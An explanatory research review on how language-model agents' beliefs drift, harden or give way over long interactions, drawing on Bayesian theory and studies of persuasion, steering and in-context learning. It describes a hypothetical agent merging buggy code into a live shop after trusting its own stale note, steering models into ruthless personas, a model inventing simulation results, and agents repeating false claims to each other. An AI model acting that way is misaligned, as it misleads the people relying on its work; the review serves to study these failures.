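# Unstable beliefs in language-model agents over long interactions: causes and detection

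## What it means for a language-model agent to hold a belief

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as produce text. The model by itself only continues text. Given a sequence of words, it computes how likely each possible next word is; the program draws one, appends it and runs the model again. The text the model can read at any moment is its context. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with tools, which it uses by writing commands, such as to open a file or run a program. Software carries out each command and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. Agents work for hours, sometimes months. Over that time, what an agent treats as true may change without good reason, or stay the same when the facts have changed.

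In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a coding agent is repairing the refund feature of an online shop. It edits some code and runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The refund test fails, then passes when the agent reruns it without changing anything. Programmers call such a test flaky, and the agent writes in its working text that the refund test may be flaky.

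Some hours later the context is nearly full, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The agent therefore replaces the long history with a short summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. The summary contains the line "refund test is flaky". Before the session ends, the agent copies the line into a notes file, which is part of its persistent memory, the files or databases that are kept for later sessions to use. A week later, in a new session, the agent reads the notes and runs the refund test, which fails. This time a real bug caused the failure, but the agent merges the code into the shop's live version anyway.

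### Four senses of belief

Saying that the agent came to believe the test was flaky could mean several things. The agent's *stated belief* is the answer the model gives when someone asks whether the test is flaky. Its *acted belief* is what its actions imply it takes to be true. For example, merging despite a failed test implies that the failure means little. Its *recorded belief* is the line about the test in its notes. It may also have an *internally represented belief*, a pattern in the network's activity that separates what the model treats as true from what it treats as false and helps determine its output. Researchers look for such patterns with an internal probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property like truth from the activity.

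These senses of belief can disagree. If asked, the new session might well say that a failing test always deserves a look, and still merge. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with their choice of tools before and after long interactions. It found that the two often shifted by different amounts, and cautions that an internal belief may match neither. A record can also contradict itself. In an example from *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot's record lists a microwave as both open and closed, so it is unclear whether the robot should open the door before putting a mug inside. For the internal sense, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that statements a model represents as factual at the start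 of a conversation may later be represented as non-factual.

Acted belief is the hardest of these to infer, because an action depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it believes. An agent that merges code despite a failed test may think the test is flaky, or it may put so much weight on finishing that it would merge whatever it believed about the test. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reported beliefs with their actions without assuming any particular goal. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, and in a separate context asked for a decision about the same patient. If the reported probability captured all the information the model had about the diagnosis, then learning the decision should not help someone who already knew that probability predict the true diagnosis. The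 decisions did carry extra information, so the models in effect had more information than they reported, although the gap was small for the strongest ones.

Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would also pass that check, because its decisions would carry no information. They therefore also require that decisions shift systematically as the reported probability rises.

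Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a standard model in use keeps nothing from one run to the next; what it picks up during a run does not enter its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Once the coding agent's session closes, it can no longer be questioned, and it has no activity left to probe. The next session must form any belief about the refund test from the line in the notes file, which is all that remains of the earlier session.

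### Bayes' rule and three ways to fail

To call a change of belief a failure, one needs some account of what a good change would be. The usual account is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. Suppose the coding agent starts out 20% confident that the refund test is flaky, which is odds of 1 to 4. The test then both fails and passes on unchanged code. If a flaky test would do this 40% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time, because of a temporary machine fault, the ratio is 8. The odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the agent should now be 67% confident. Although one observation has moved the agent from doubting the claim to favouring it, this is not drift, because the evidence justifies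 a change that large.

A belief is *brittle* if it changes under pressure or rewording that carries no new evidence. For example, an agent might lower its probability that a test is flaky from 67% to 30% because someone asks "are you sure?" If the person was equally likely to ask whether or not the test was flaky, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. A common form of brittleness is sycophancy, which means siding with a view because the user holds it. But people's opinions are often evidence. If the user maintains the test suite and says the test is sound, the agent should take that into account, so an experimenter who counts every concession to a user as a failure will count too many.

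*Belief drift* is a change in an agent's belief over the course of an interaction that is not justified by the evidence the agent received. Counting the same evidence more than once can cause it. Suppose an agent reruns a test once and sees an odd result in the tool's output, then sees that result again in a summary and a third time in its notes. If the agent multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 8 each time, they go from 1:4 to 128:1, a probability of over 99%.

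*Entrenchment* is the failure to revise a belief when evidence against it arrives. Suppose a log shows that the passing run used an old copy of the code. The pass is then almost no evidence about flakiness, and the agent should go back to about 20%. An entrenched agent stays at 67%. Entrenchment and brittleness are separate failures rather than opposite ends of a scale, since brittleness is a response to something that is not evidence. The same agent might give way to a displeased user and later ignore the log.

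*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models do not update accurately by Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the right answer. Stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but across separate conversations their probabilities often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible answers should add up to one. Bayes' rule is therefore used here as a standard for judging models, not as a description of what they do.

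### The martingale property

Using Bayes' rule directly requires the likelihoods, and outside toy problems no one knows them. Researchers therefore lean on a consequence of the rule that they can check without them. Before the evidence comes in, a good updater's probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it might hold afterwards, weighting each by how likely it is to arise:

P(H) = E[P_later(H)]

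Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The average equals P(H) because it is the sum, over each possible piece of evidence E, of P(E) × P(H given E). Each term equals P(H and E), and these terms add up to P(H).

The coding agent's numbers are consistent with this. If its belief starts at 20%, it should give the fail-then-pass pattern a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. Seeing the pattern would raise its belief to 67%, and not seeing it would lower its belief to just under 14%. The average of these two values, weighted by 0.12 and 0.88, is 20%. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst pictures a bar running from 0 to 1, with a weight at each opinion one might come to hold, heavier where that opinion is more likely. Present belief must be at the point where the bar balances.

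Suppose an agent is 70% confident of a claim but is sure that it will be 80% confident by the end of the afternoon. The average of its possible later beliefs is then 80%, so it should already be 80% confident. It can stay at 70% if the rise is only probable. For example, a four-in-five chance of rising to 80% and a one-in-five chance of falling to 30% average out at exactly 70%. But the agent should not treat every possible result as support for the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this error with witch trials in which fleeing proved a woman's guilt, and staying proved it too, because the devil was assumed to have detained her. An agent makes the same error if it reads each failure of the refund test as flakiness and each pass as a sign that the fault comes and goes.

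A Bayesian's beliefs can still swing widely. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the movement of a belief p as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p). They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, before two fair coins are tossed, the probability of two heads is 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability goes to 1/2 and then to 1 or 0, a movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0. An agent whose belief swings between 20% and 80% all day and ends up no more certain has moved too much for what it learned.

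They also find that a single record of wild swings can be enough to rule out good updating, while a single record of tiny movements never is. That is awkward for anyone looking for entrenchment. An agent that stays at 67% whatever the logs show satisfies the martingale equation perfectly, since its later belief always equals its present one. To catch it, someone has to look at the evidence it ignored. (The terms vary here. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, build a measurement on the martingale property and give the name "entrenchment" to beliefs that predictably move further the way they already lean. On the definitions above, that is drift.)

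The property also has limits as a standard, and one matters especially for agents. Briggs (2009) argues in *Distorted Reflection* that one should match one's expected future belief only if one is certain to update properly, on true evidence. The typical exceptions, according to *Diachronic Dutch Books*, are people who suspect that they will forget something or reason badly. An agent that is about to compact its history has reason to suspect both. If it foresees that the summary will lose the word "may" and that its successor will be 95% confident as a result, it should not become 95% confident now. The property fails in this case because of a fault in the summary, not in the agent's present belief. Dorst adds a more general exception, which is that agents who are rationally unsure what the rational opinion is can violate the property without being irrational.

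The average is taken over what the agent itself considers possible. An experimenter who knows that the refund test is flaky should expect the agent's belief that it is flaky to rise from 20% to about 35% on average, because the telltale pattern is more likely than the agent thinks. To someone who knows the answer, an agent that is learning will appear to move steadily towards the truth. Movement is suspicious when someone could have predicted it from the agent's own belief without knowing the answer.

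### Belief states

So far the agent has had one claim to worry about. A real task involves many that hang together, and some of them stop being true along the way. Researchers who study planning under uncertainty handle this with a *belief state*. Write s_t for the state of the world at step t, which the agent cannot see directly, and h_t for the history of its actions and observations up to then. The belief state gives every possible state s a probability:

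b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

For the refund problem there might be four states, with the test flaky or sound and the code buggy or correct, so b_t is a list of four numbers that sum to one. The belief state is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has it, the rest of the history cannot improve its decisions. After each action a and observation o, the agent can compute the new list from the old one:

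b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b_t(s)

The sum updates the old probabilities to account for whatever the action may have changed. The factor in front applies Bayes' rule again, raising the probability of states that made the observation likely.

This suggests that a perfect compaction could discard the afternoon's history as long as it kept the four numbers. The summary "Refund test is flaky" instead presents a 67% probability as certain and omits the question of whether the code also has a bug, which the next session needed.

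The formula also allows for changes in the world. If a colleague has promised to repair the test on Thursday, the agent can predict that next week it will be less confident in "the test is flaky". This does not violate the martingale property, because the sentence describes a different state of the world each week. The property holds for claims with a fixed date, such as "the test was flaky on Monday", but notes files tend to omit the date.

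Ordinary language-model agents keep no such list. As Luo and colleagues describe, the growing context mixes evidence about past states with the agent's own intermediate judgments, and it becomes hard to tell which facts still hold. At each step, the model has to work out the current state of the world again from a text that includes its own earlier guesses.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

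Some philosophers and computer scientists would object that a language-model agent has no beliefs to update. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot plays a character who has beliefs but has none of its own. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If it generates that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one and several objects were consistent with the text so far. They would also say that a model that calls France the football world champions, because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022, is role-playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018 rather than making an honest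 mistake.

This argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents. According to a footnote in the paper, the chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down where the player cannot see it. A coding agent with a notes file routinely does something similar. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) moves some way in this direction. It bases its doubt about simple chatbots on their inability to check their words against the world and correct them, and grants that tools which let a system consult the world "increasingly legitimise more literal talk of belief". An agent that can rerun the refund test has such a tool, though it may not use it.

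An older objection holds that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training aimed at with how the system does the job. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth, some of the time, as a by-product. A model may likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction. They leave it open whether any model does, and set four conditions that an internal representation would have to meet, each to a greater or lesser degree, before it was worth calling belief-like:

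- Accuracy: it gets things right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and it does not change when a sentence says the same thing in other words.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output, so that tampering with it changes what the model does.

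No single condition is enough for belief. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that had read truth from a model's activity with high accuracy and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the data. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself. Coherence alone is also not enough, since "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent a property as "this is true". There is some weak evidence that current models fail the uniformity condition, because the direction in a network's activity that marks truth seems to differ even between closely related kinds of statement.

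*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. The rival view requires some internal structure that reflects the believed proposition, perhaps a sentence in an inner language of thought.

The predictive view can be tested, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They gave each model 16 different prompts per case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision. They then inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some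 of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the best models, the answer to one plain question about probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. The predictions were much worse for weak models, whose decisions also depended on how a problem was framed. Many acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet.

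That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do, at least in single decisions. It doesn't settle the philosophical question, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Many researchers avoid the question by using an operational definition. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it reports when asked, without assuming that anything inside the model corresponds to them. This makes beliefs easy to measure, but it leaves open whether the agent would act on the probabilities it reports and whose beliefs they are.

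For long-running agents, it matters in practice whether a belief belongs to the model or to an instance, meaning the model together with the particular text in its context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which round of reasoning came before, so the belief belongs in good part to the instance. Two sessions of the coding agent could therefore read the same notes and form different beliefs about the refund test. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly defer the question of how the beliefs of different instances should relate to one another over time, but note that it may matter more once models have persistent memory.

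## How evidence in the context adds up to a sudden change

A new session of the coding agent has to form its view of the refund test from the text it reads. Researchers call this in-context learning. In the usual demonstration, someone gives a model a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, then one more English word. The model translates the last word without being told to and without any change to its weights.

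Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that this ability comes from the way documents hang together. A biography stays a biography for many pages, so a model that is learning to predict the next word does better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden property a concept. Examples in a prompt share a concept too, and the model infers it in the same way. If x is the context, y the next output and c a concept, then

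p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) × p(c | x)

The model's behaviour is a mixture of what each concept would lead to, weighted by how probable that concept is given the context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict how many examples it takes for one concept to become more probable than another.

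### Adding up the log odds

They consider just two concepts. Let c be "this assistant has a ruthless personality" and c′ be "it does not". Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so it adds their logarithms:

log odds of c after N examples = log odds before any examples + log Bayes factor of the examples

The starting log odds, b, are a bias. Since developers train assistants to be pleasant, b is well below zero for a ruthless personality.

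If every example carried the same independent evidence, the second part would grow in proportion to N. Real models learn more slowly than that, and earlier experiments had found that the benefit of each further example falls off as a power of its position in the list. So suppose the nth example adds about A × n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total for N examples is roughly

∫₀ᴺ A n^(−α) dn = A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

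where γ stands for the constant A/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 the evidence grows as the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many examples. Nothing in Bayes' rule requires this discount for independent examples. Bigelow and colleagues put it in because models behave that way.

The last part of the model covers direct intervention on the network. At any layer, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, v. Researchers can average the lists recorded with ruthless answers, subtract the average for the opposite answers, and get a direction, d. They then add m × d to the activity while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. If the network reads the log odds of a concept from a weighted sum of its activity, w·v, the addition changes them by m × (w·d). That amount is the same whatever the text says, so steering acts like a change in the starting bias. Writing a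 for w·d gives the whole model:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

p(c | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The second line is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns log odds into a probability. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest where the log odds are zero and the probability is one half.

### Where the balance tips

With no steering, a bias of −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are −4 + √N. The table compares this case with two others.

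| Examples (N) | b = −4, γ = 1 | b = −3, γ = 1 | b = −8, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which c becomes the more probable concept:

N* = (−(b + a × m) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a bias of −4 puts the crossover at 16 examples and a bias of −3 puts it at 9. With no examples in the context, the two models' probabilities are 2% and 5%, and a tester might well call them equally safe. After twelve examples, the probabilities are 37% and 61%. A larger α makes the crossover even more sensitive to the bias. At α = 0.75 the exponent is 4, and the same change in bias moves the crossover from 256 examples to 81.

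How sudden the change looks depends on the bias and γ, and on what is measured. In the first column the probability never rises by much more than three percentage points per example, so the change is gradual. Doubling both the bias and γ, as in the last column, keeps the crossover at 16 but makes the curve about twice as steep there. If an agent always takes the more probable option, its actions do not change until the crossover, and then they change completely. The example that triggers the switch need not be special, since the evidence had been building up over the earlier examples. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, a 2023 forerunner of this work, had suggested that learning from context might include such sudden changes.

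### The persona experiments

To test the model, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the assistant would say a given statement. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 earlier questions and answers, all consistent with one personality, then asked a new question and measured the probability the language model gave to the matching answer. They did this at 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random contexts each time.

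The equation's four constants, b, γ, α and a, were fitted separately for each personality. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, predictions for data left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. Two other models of similar size had overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97, though for one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation for crossover points was only 0.91. The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on a personality after only a few examples. The equation stopped fitting under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards fifty-fifty.

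These are good fits for an equation with four constants, but they don't test whether it can predict behavior at longer contexts than those it was fitted to. The held-out data were particular steering strengths, so the fit included data from every context length. Nobody used the first twenty examples of a conversation to predict behavior at the hundredth. Averaging over 100 contexts also hides how much individual contexts differ, and a working agent has only one. The "belief" here is also about what sort of character is answering, which is quite different from a belief about whether a test is flaky.

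### Mixed and contradictory evidence

Every example in the persona experiments supported the same concept, but in an agent's context some tool results support a claim and others contradict it. The equation extends naturally to mixed evidence because its derivation counts the examples that fail to match each concept. With k examples for c and j against, the evidence term becomes γ(k − j)/N^α, where N is k + j. In the first case in the table, 25 supporting examples gave a probability of 73%. If 5 of the 25 contradict c instead, the evidence term falls from 5 to 3 and the probability falls to 27%. The experiments did not test this implication of the formula.

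*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) analyzes mathematically a related case in which some examples come with a garbled instruction, such as one with a typo. A model can still settle on the intended task if the evidence from the examples grows faster than the combined harm of the errors. If every example has its own error, the analysis gives no unconditional guarantee of this.

The order of the evidence affects real models, although it makes no difference in the extended formula. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide over three rounds whether to convict a defendant. Large models tracked the correct Bayesian probabilities moderately well, but their probability of convicting dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling them to update by Bayes' rule did not fix this.

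A sudden response to contradictory evidence can still be reasonable. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 1,000 numbers scattered around 300, followed without warning by numbers scattered around 700. The model's average prediction moved quickly to 700, while its uncertainty widened and took about 300 tokens (here, numbers and commas) to settle. This is roughly how someone should respond if they think the source may have changed. If they were sure it never changed, their estimate would have moved gradually from 300 towards 500. An agent needs the same flexibility as the model when a colleague repairs the refund test.

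### How much evidence a belief is worth

Researchers have disputed for some years whether language models are Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property in three experiments and found violations. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the milder view that a Bayesian model can be useful for a system that only roughly follows it, partly because the deviations are informative.

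In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models had to identify invented classes of protein from experimental results, with all the probabilities they needed in the prompt. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but matched the ideal Bayesian when it could.

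Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested larger models and found that accurate answers can hide a problem with how models weigh new evidence. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but a new toss should change the estimate much more after two tosses than after forty. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion weights, the results of 64 coin tosses, either one by one or as totals in a single line, followed by 16 new tosses. The 64 old tosses should influence the final estimate four times as much as the 16 new ones. From the actual influence, they calculated how many tosses of evidence the model's old belief counted as.

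The old tosses should have counted as 64 in both formats. They counted as between 20 and 53 when they were written out, and as between 9 and 151 when they were given as totals. With totals, the 397-billion-weight model came no closer to 64 than the 8-billion ones. The same information can therefore give one model a brittle belief that changes too easily, as at 9, and another an entrenched belief that resists evidence that should change it, as at 151.

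Small changes in layout mattered too. When the new tosses continued the line of old ones, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss did not change in response. In another test, Li and colleagues described 100 tosses in prose and changed the coin's bias halfway through, and three small models based their predictions mostly on the second half. Their explanation is that a model keeps no running count of its evidence and makes a new estimate from the text each time it answers, so the strength of its belief depends on what it recovers from the text at that point.

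If that is right, writing down the count should help, and it did. When allowed to reason first, three of the models wrote out the old and new totals and added them, and then gave the 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67 in either format. When a model miscounted, it followed its wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list. A summary produced by compaction should therefore state how much evidence supports a claim, but this helps only if the agent uses the number.

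Li and colleagues also qualify the idea that steering changes a model's prior. Bigelow and colleagues kept the added direction in place throughout. When Li and colleagues added a direction only briefly, two models with 8 billion weights each changed their answer, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the change. The same number of tosses removed far less of a belief based on real tosses. In a newer model with 27 billion weights, the change lasted about as well as an ordinary belief.

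### Text the agent wrote itself

A large part of an agent's context is its own earlier output, and treating that output as evidence can make the agent far too confident. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. Because the prize was always in the opened box in its training data, the model now predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half.

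The model's mistake is to treat its own action as an observation. It should learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having chosen that box. A coding agent could make the same mistake with its notes. In ordinary text, "this test is flaky" usually comes from an engineer who has looked into it. If the agent writes that line as a guess and later reads it as if it came from such an engineer, it relies on an investigation that never took place. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a model to distinguish its actions from observations, so how much this problem affects a given agent has to be measured.

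In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers in view. Those answers added no information about the world, so the model's probabilities, averaged over many runs, should not have changed. They drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. This is mildly reassuring, because the probabilities did not keep growing more extreme, but the model never acted on an answer or built further work on it, as an agent would.

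Models can also react differently to the same words depending on whose they appear to be. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented eight pieces of reckless advice either as examples of how the assistant responds or as documents to consult, then asked a broad set of other questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of harmful answers stayed below 1% with the documents and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with the examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such gap.

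A Bayesian account can explain the difference, since a quoted document is weak evidence of how the assistant itself behaves. The effect of context length is harder to explain this way. With the financial advice, the gap in Gemini was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. Bigelow and colleagues' equation cannot produce that decline, because its curve only rises as consistent examples are added.

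### Sudden changes with other causes

Some abrupt changes involve no build-up. In the persuasion experiments of *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 61.8% of the models' belief changes came after the first message. The equation allows for this if one message carries enough evidence, but the number of messages is then little help in predicting when an agent's belief will change. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary prose, where the amount of evidence varies enormously between texts. This matters for agents because their logs are closer to prose than to a list of 128 matching answers.

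An agent may also fail suddenly because it has too much to keep track of. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) increased the number of facts that agents had to track in three artificial environments, and how much those facts depended on one another. As these increased, performance stayed high, then collapsed within a narrow range. From outside, this could look like a sudden change of belief, but the remedies differ. An overloaded agent needs less to track, while an agent whose belief has changed needs evidence against the new belief. The errors may help distinguish the two causes, since accumulated evidence should push an agent towards one wrong answer, such as "the test is flaky", whereas overload would more likely produce a variety of mistakes.

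## How reading, debate and repeated claims shift a model's views

An agent's context fills with documents, arguments from other agents and repeated remarks from users, and seldom includes a list of 128 matching answers. Geng and colleagues, whose comparison of models' answers with their choice of tools was described earlier, measured how far this material shifts a model's views.

Researchers asked a model a question, gave it one of four activities, and then asked the same question again. In the debate activity, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In persuasion, one model was told to change the other's opinion using a single technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In reading, the model received up to 80,000 words of a political text and had to summarise the parts that captured its spirit. In research, the model looked the text up on the web and wrote a report.

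The debates and persuasion attempts used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests of doubtful safety, on which the two models initially disagreed. In one dilemma, street artists want to hold a loud performance in a public square before the city has issued the permit for amplified sound. For reading and research, Geng and colleagues used 51 political questions, on topics such as gun control and the minimum wage, and 14 texts, seven conservative and seven progressive. To measure acted beliefs, they put the model in a situation where it had to decide or act, and GPT-5-mini judged which side its action implied.

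The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed, with stated belief before the slash and acted belief after it. The persuasion column covers persuasion with facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
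| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

### Arguments, books and web searches

Argument changed GPT-5's views far more than reading did. Facts changed its answers most often, but every technique changed at least 60% of them. The other models showed different patterns. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answers more often in open debate than when its partner used only facts, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answers most often in response to empathy (29.3%).

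Part of GPT-5's figure may be due to its partner, Claude, which often refused the doubtful requests. Geng and colleagues say these refusals made Claude more likely to persuade the other model that a request might be harmful. A model that becomes warier of such a request after hearing the case against it has changed its view, but few people would call that a malfunction.

Grok 4 changed an average of 27.2% of its answers after reading, but the share varied widely by text. It changed 51.0% after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. The models generally moved towards the political leaning of the text they read, and conservative texts moved them further. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' first answers, which were mostly progressive and so left more room to move right.

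For every model, research changed stated beliefs less than reading did. The research agents mostly kept short excerpts and wrote short summaries, partly because their developers restrict the copying of copyrighted text. As a result, much less of each book ended up in the context.

Longer exposure increased some shifts but not others. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude changed early and then levelled off, but their actions kept changing. The shift from reading conservative texts grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while the shift from progressive texts usually came early or not at all.

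Questioning an agent halfway through a job could give false reassurance if its actions keep changing after its answers have settled, but the measure of acted belief is the weakest part of the study. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny entry to a traveller with missing documents. The judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with no political views might also deny entry because of the missing documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions also changed in 23% to 33% of cases whichever text it had read, from Machiavelli to a speech by Bernie Sanders, while its stated beliefs changed in 4% to 33%. Because the rate for actions hardly depended on the text, many of the actions would probably have varied anyway.

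### Removing the relevant sentences

A book could change a model's answer about gun control through what it says about guns or through its general outlook. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues used an embedding model to score how close each sentence's meaning was to the question. They then blanked out the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences and had the model read the rest. In a second test, the model read only those closest sentences. They tried this with Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on six of the texts and ten of the questions.

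After reading the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, and it still did so in 83% to 90% of cases after the most relevant sentences were removed. With 200 sentences removed, the share of answers DeepSeek changed fell from 16.7% to 6.7% for the conservative texts but rose from 10% to 27.8% for the progressive ones. Each percentage is based on about 30 answers, so one changed answer moves it by more than three percentage points.

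Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from a text's broad framing rather than its specific information. Their companion test makes this less clear, because the 50 most relevant conservative sentences, read alone, also changed 90% of Grok 4's answers. Either those sentences or the book with 200 sentences blanked out was enough to shift answers, as one would expect if the book repeats its argument many times. An 80,000-word book has perhaps 3,500 sentences, so blanking out 200 leaves plenty that bear on the question.

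In a scheduling task in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), some agents repeatedly and falsely told the others that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim and asked it again. Agents who saw the full conversation gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the one message that seemed most necessary to the error reduced this only to 50%, but a method that looked for all the repeated support and removed it reduced it to 2%. An experimenter who removed only the one message could have wrongly concluded that the messages hardly mattered.

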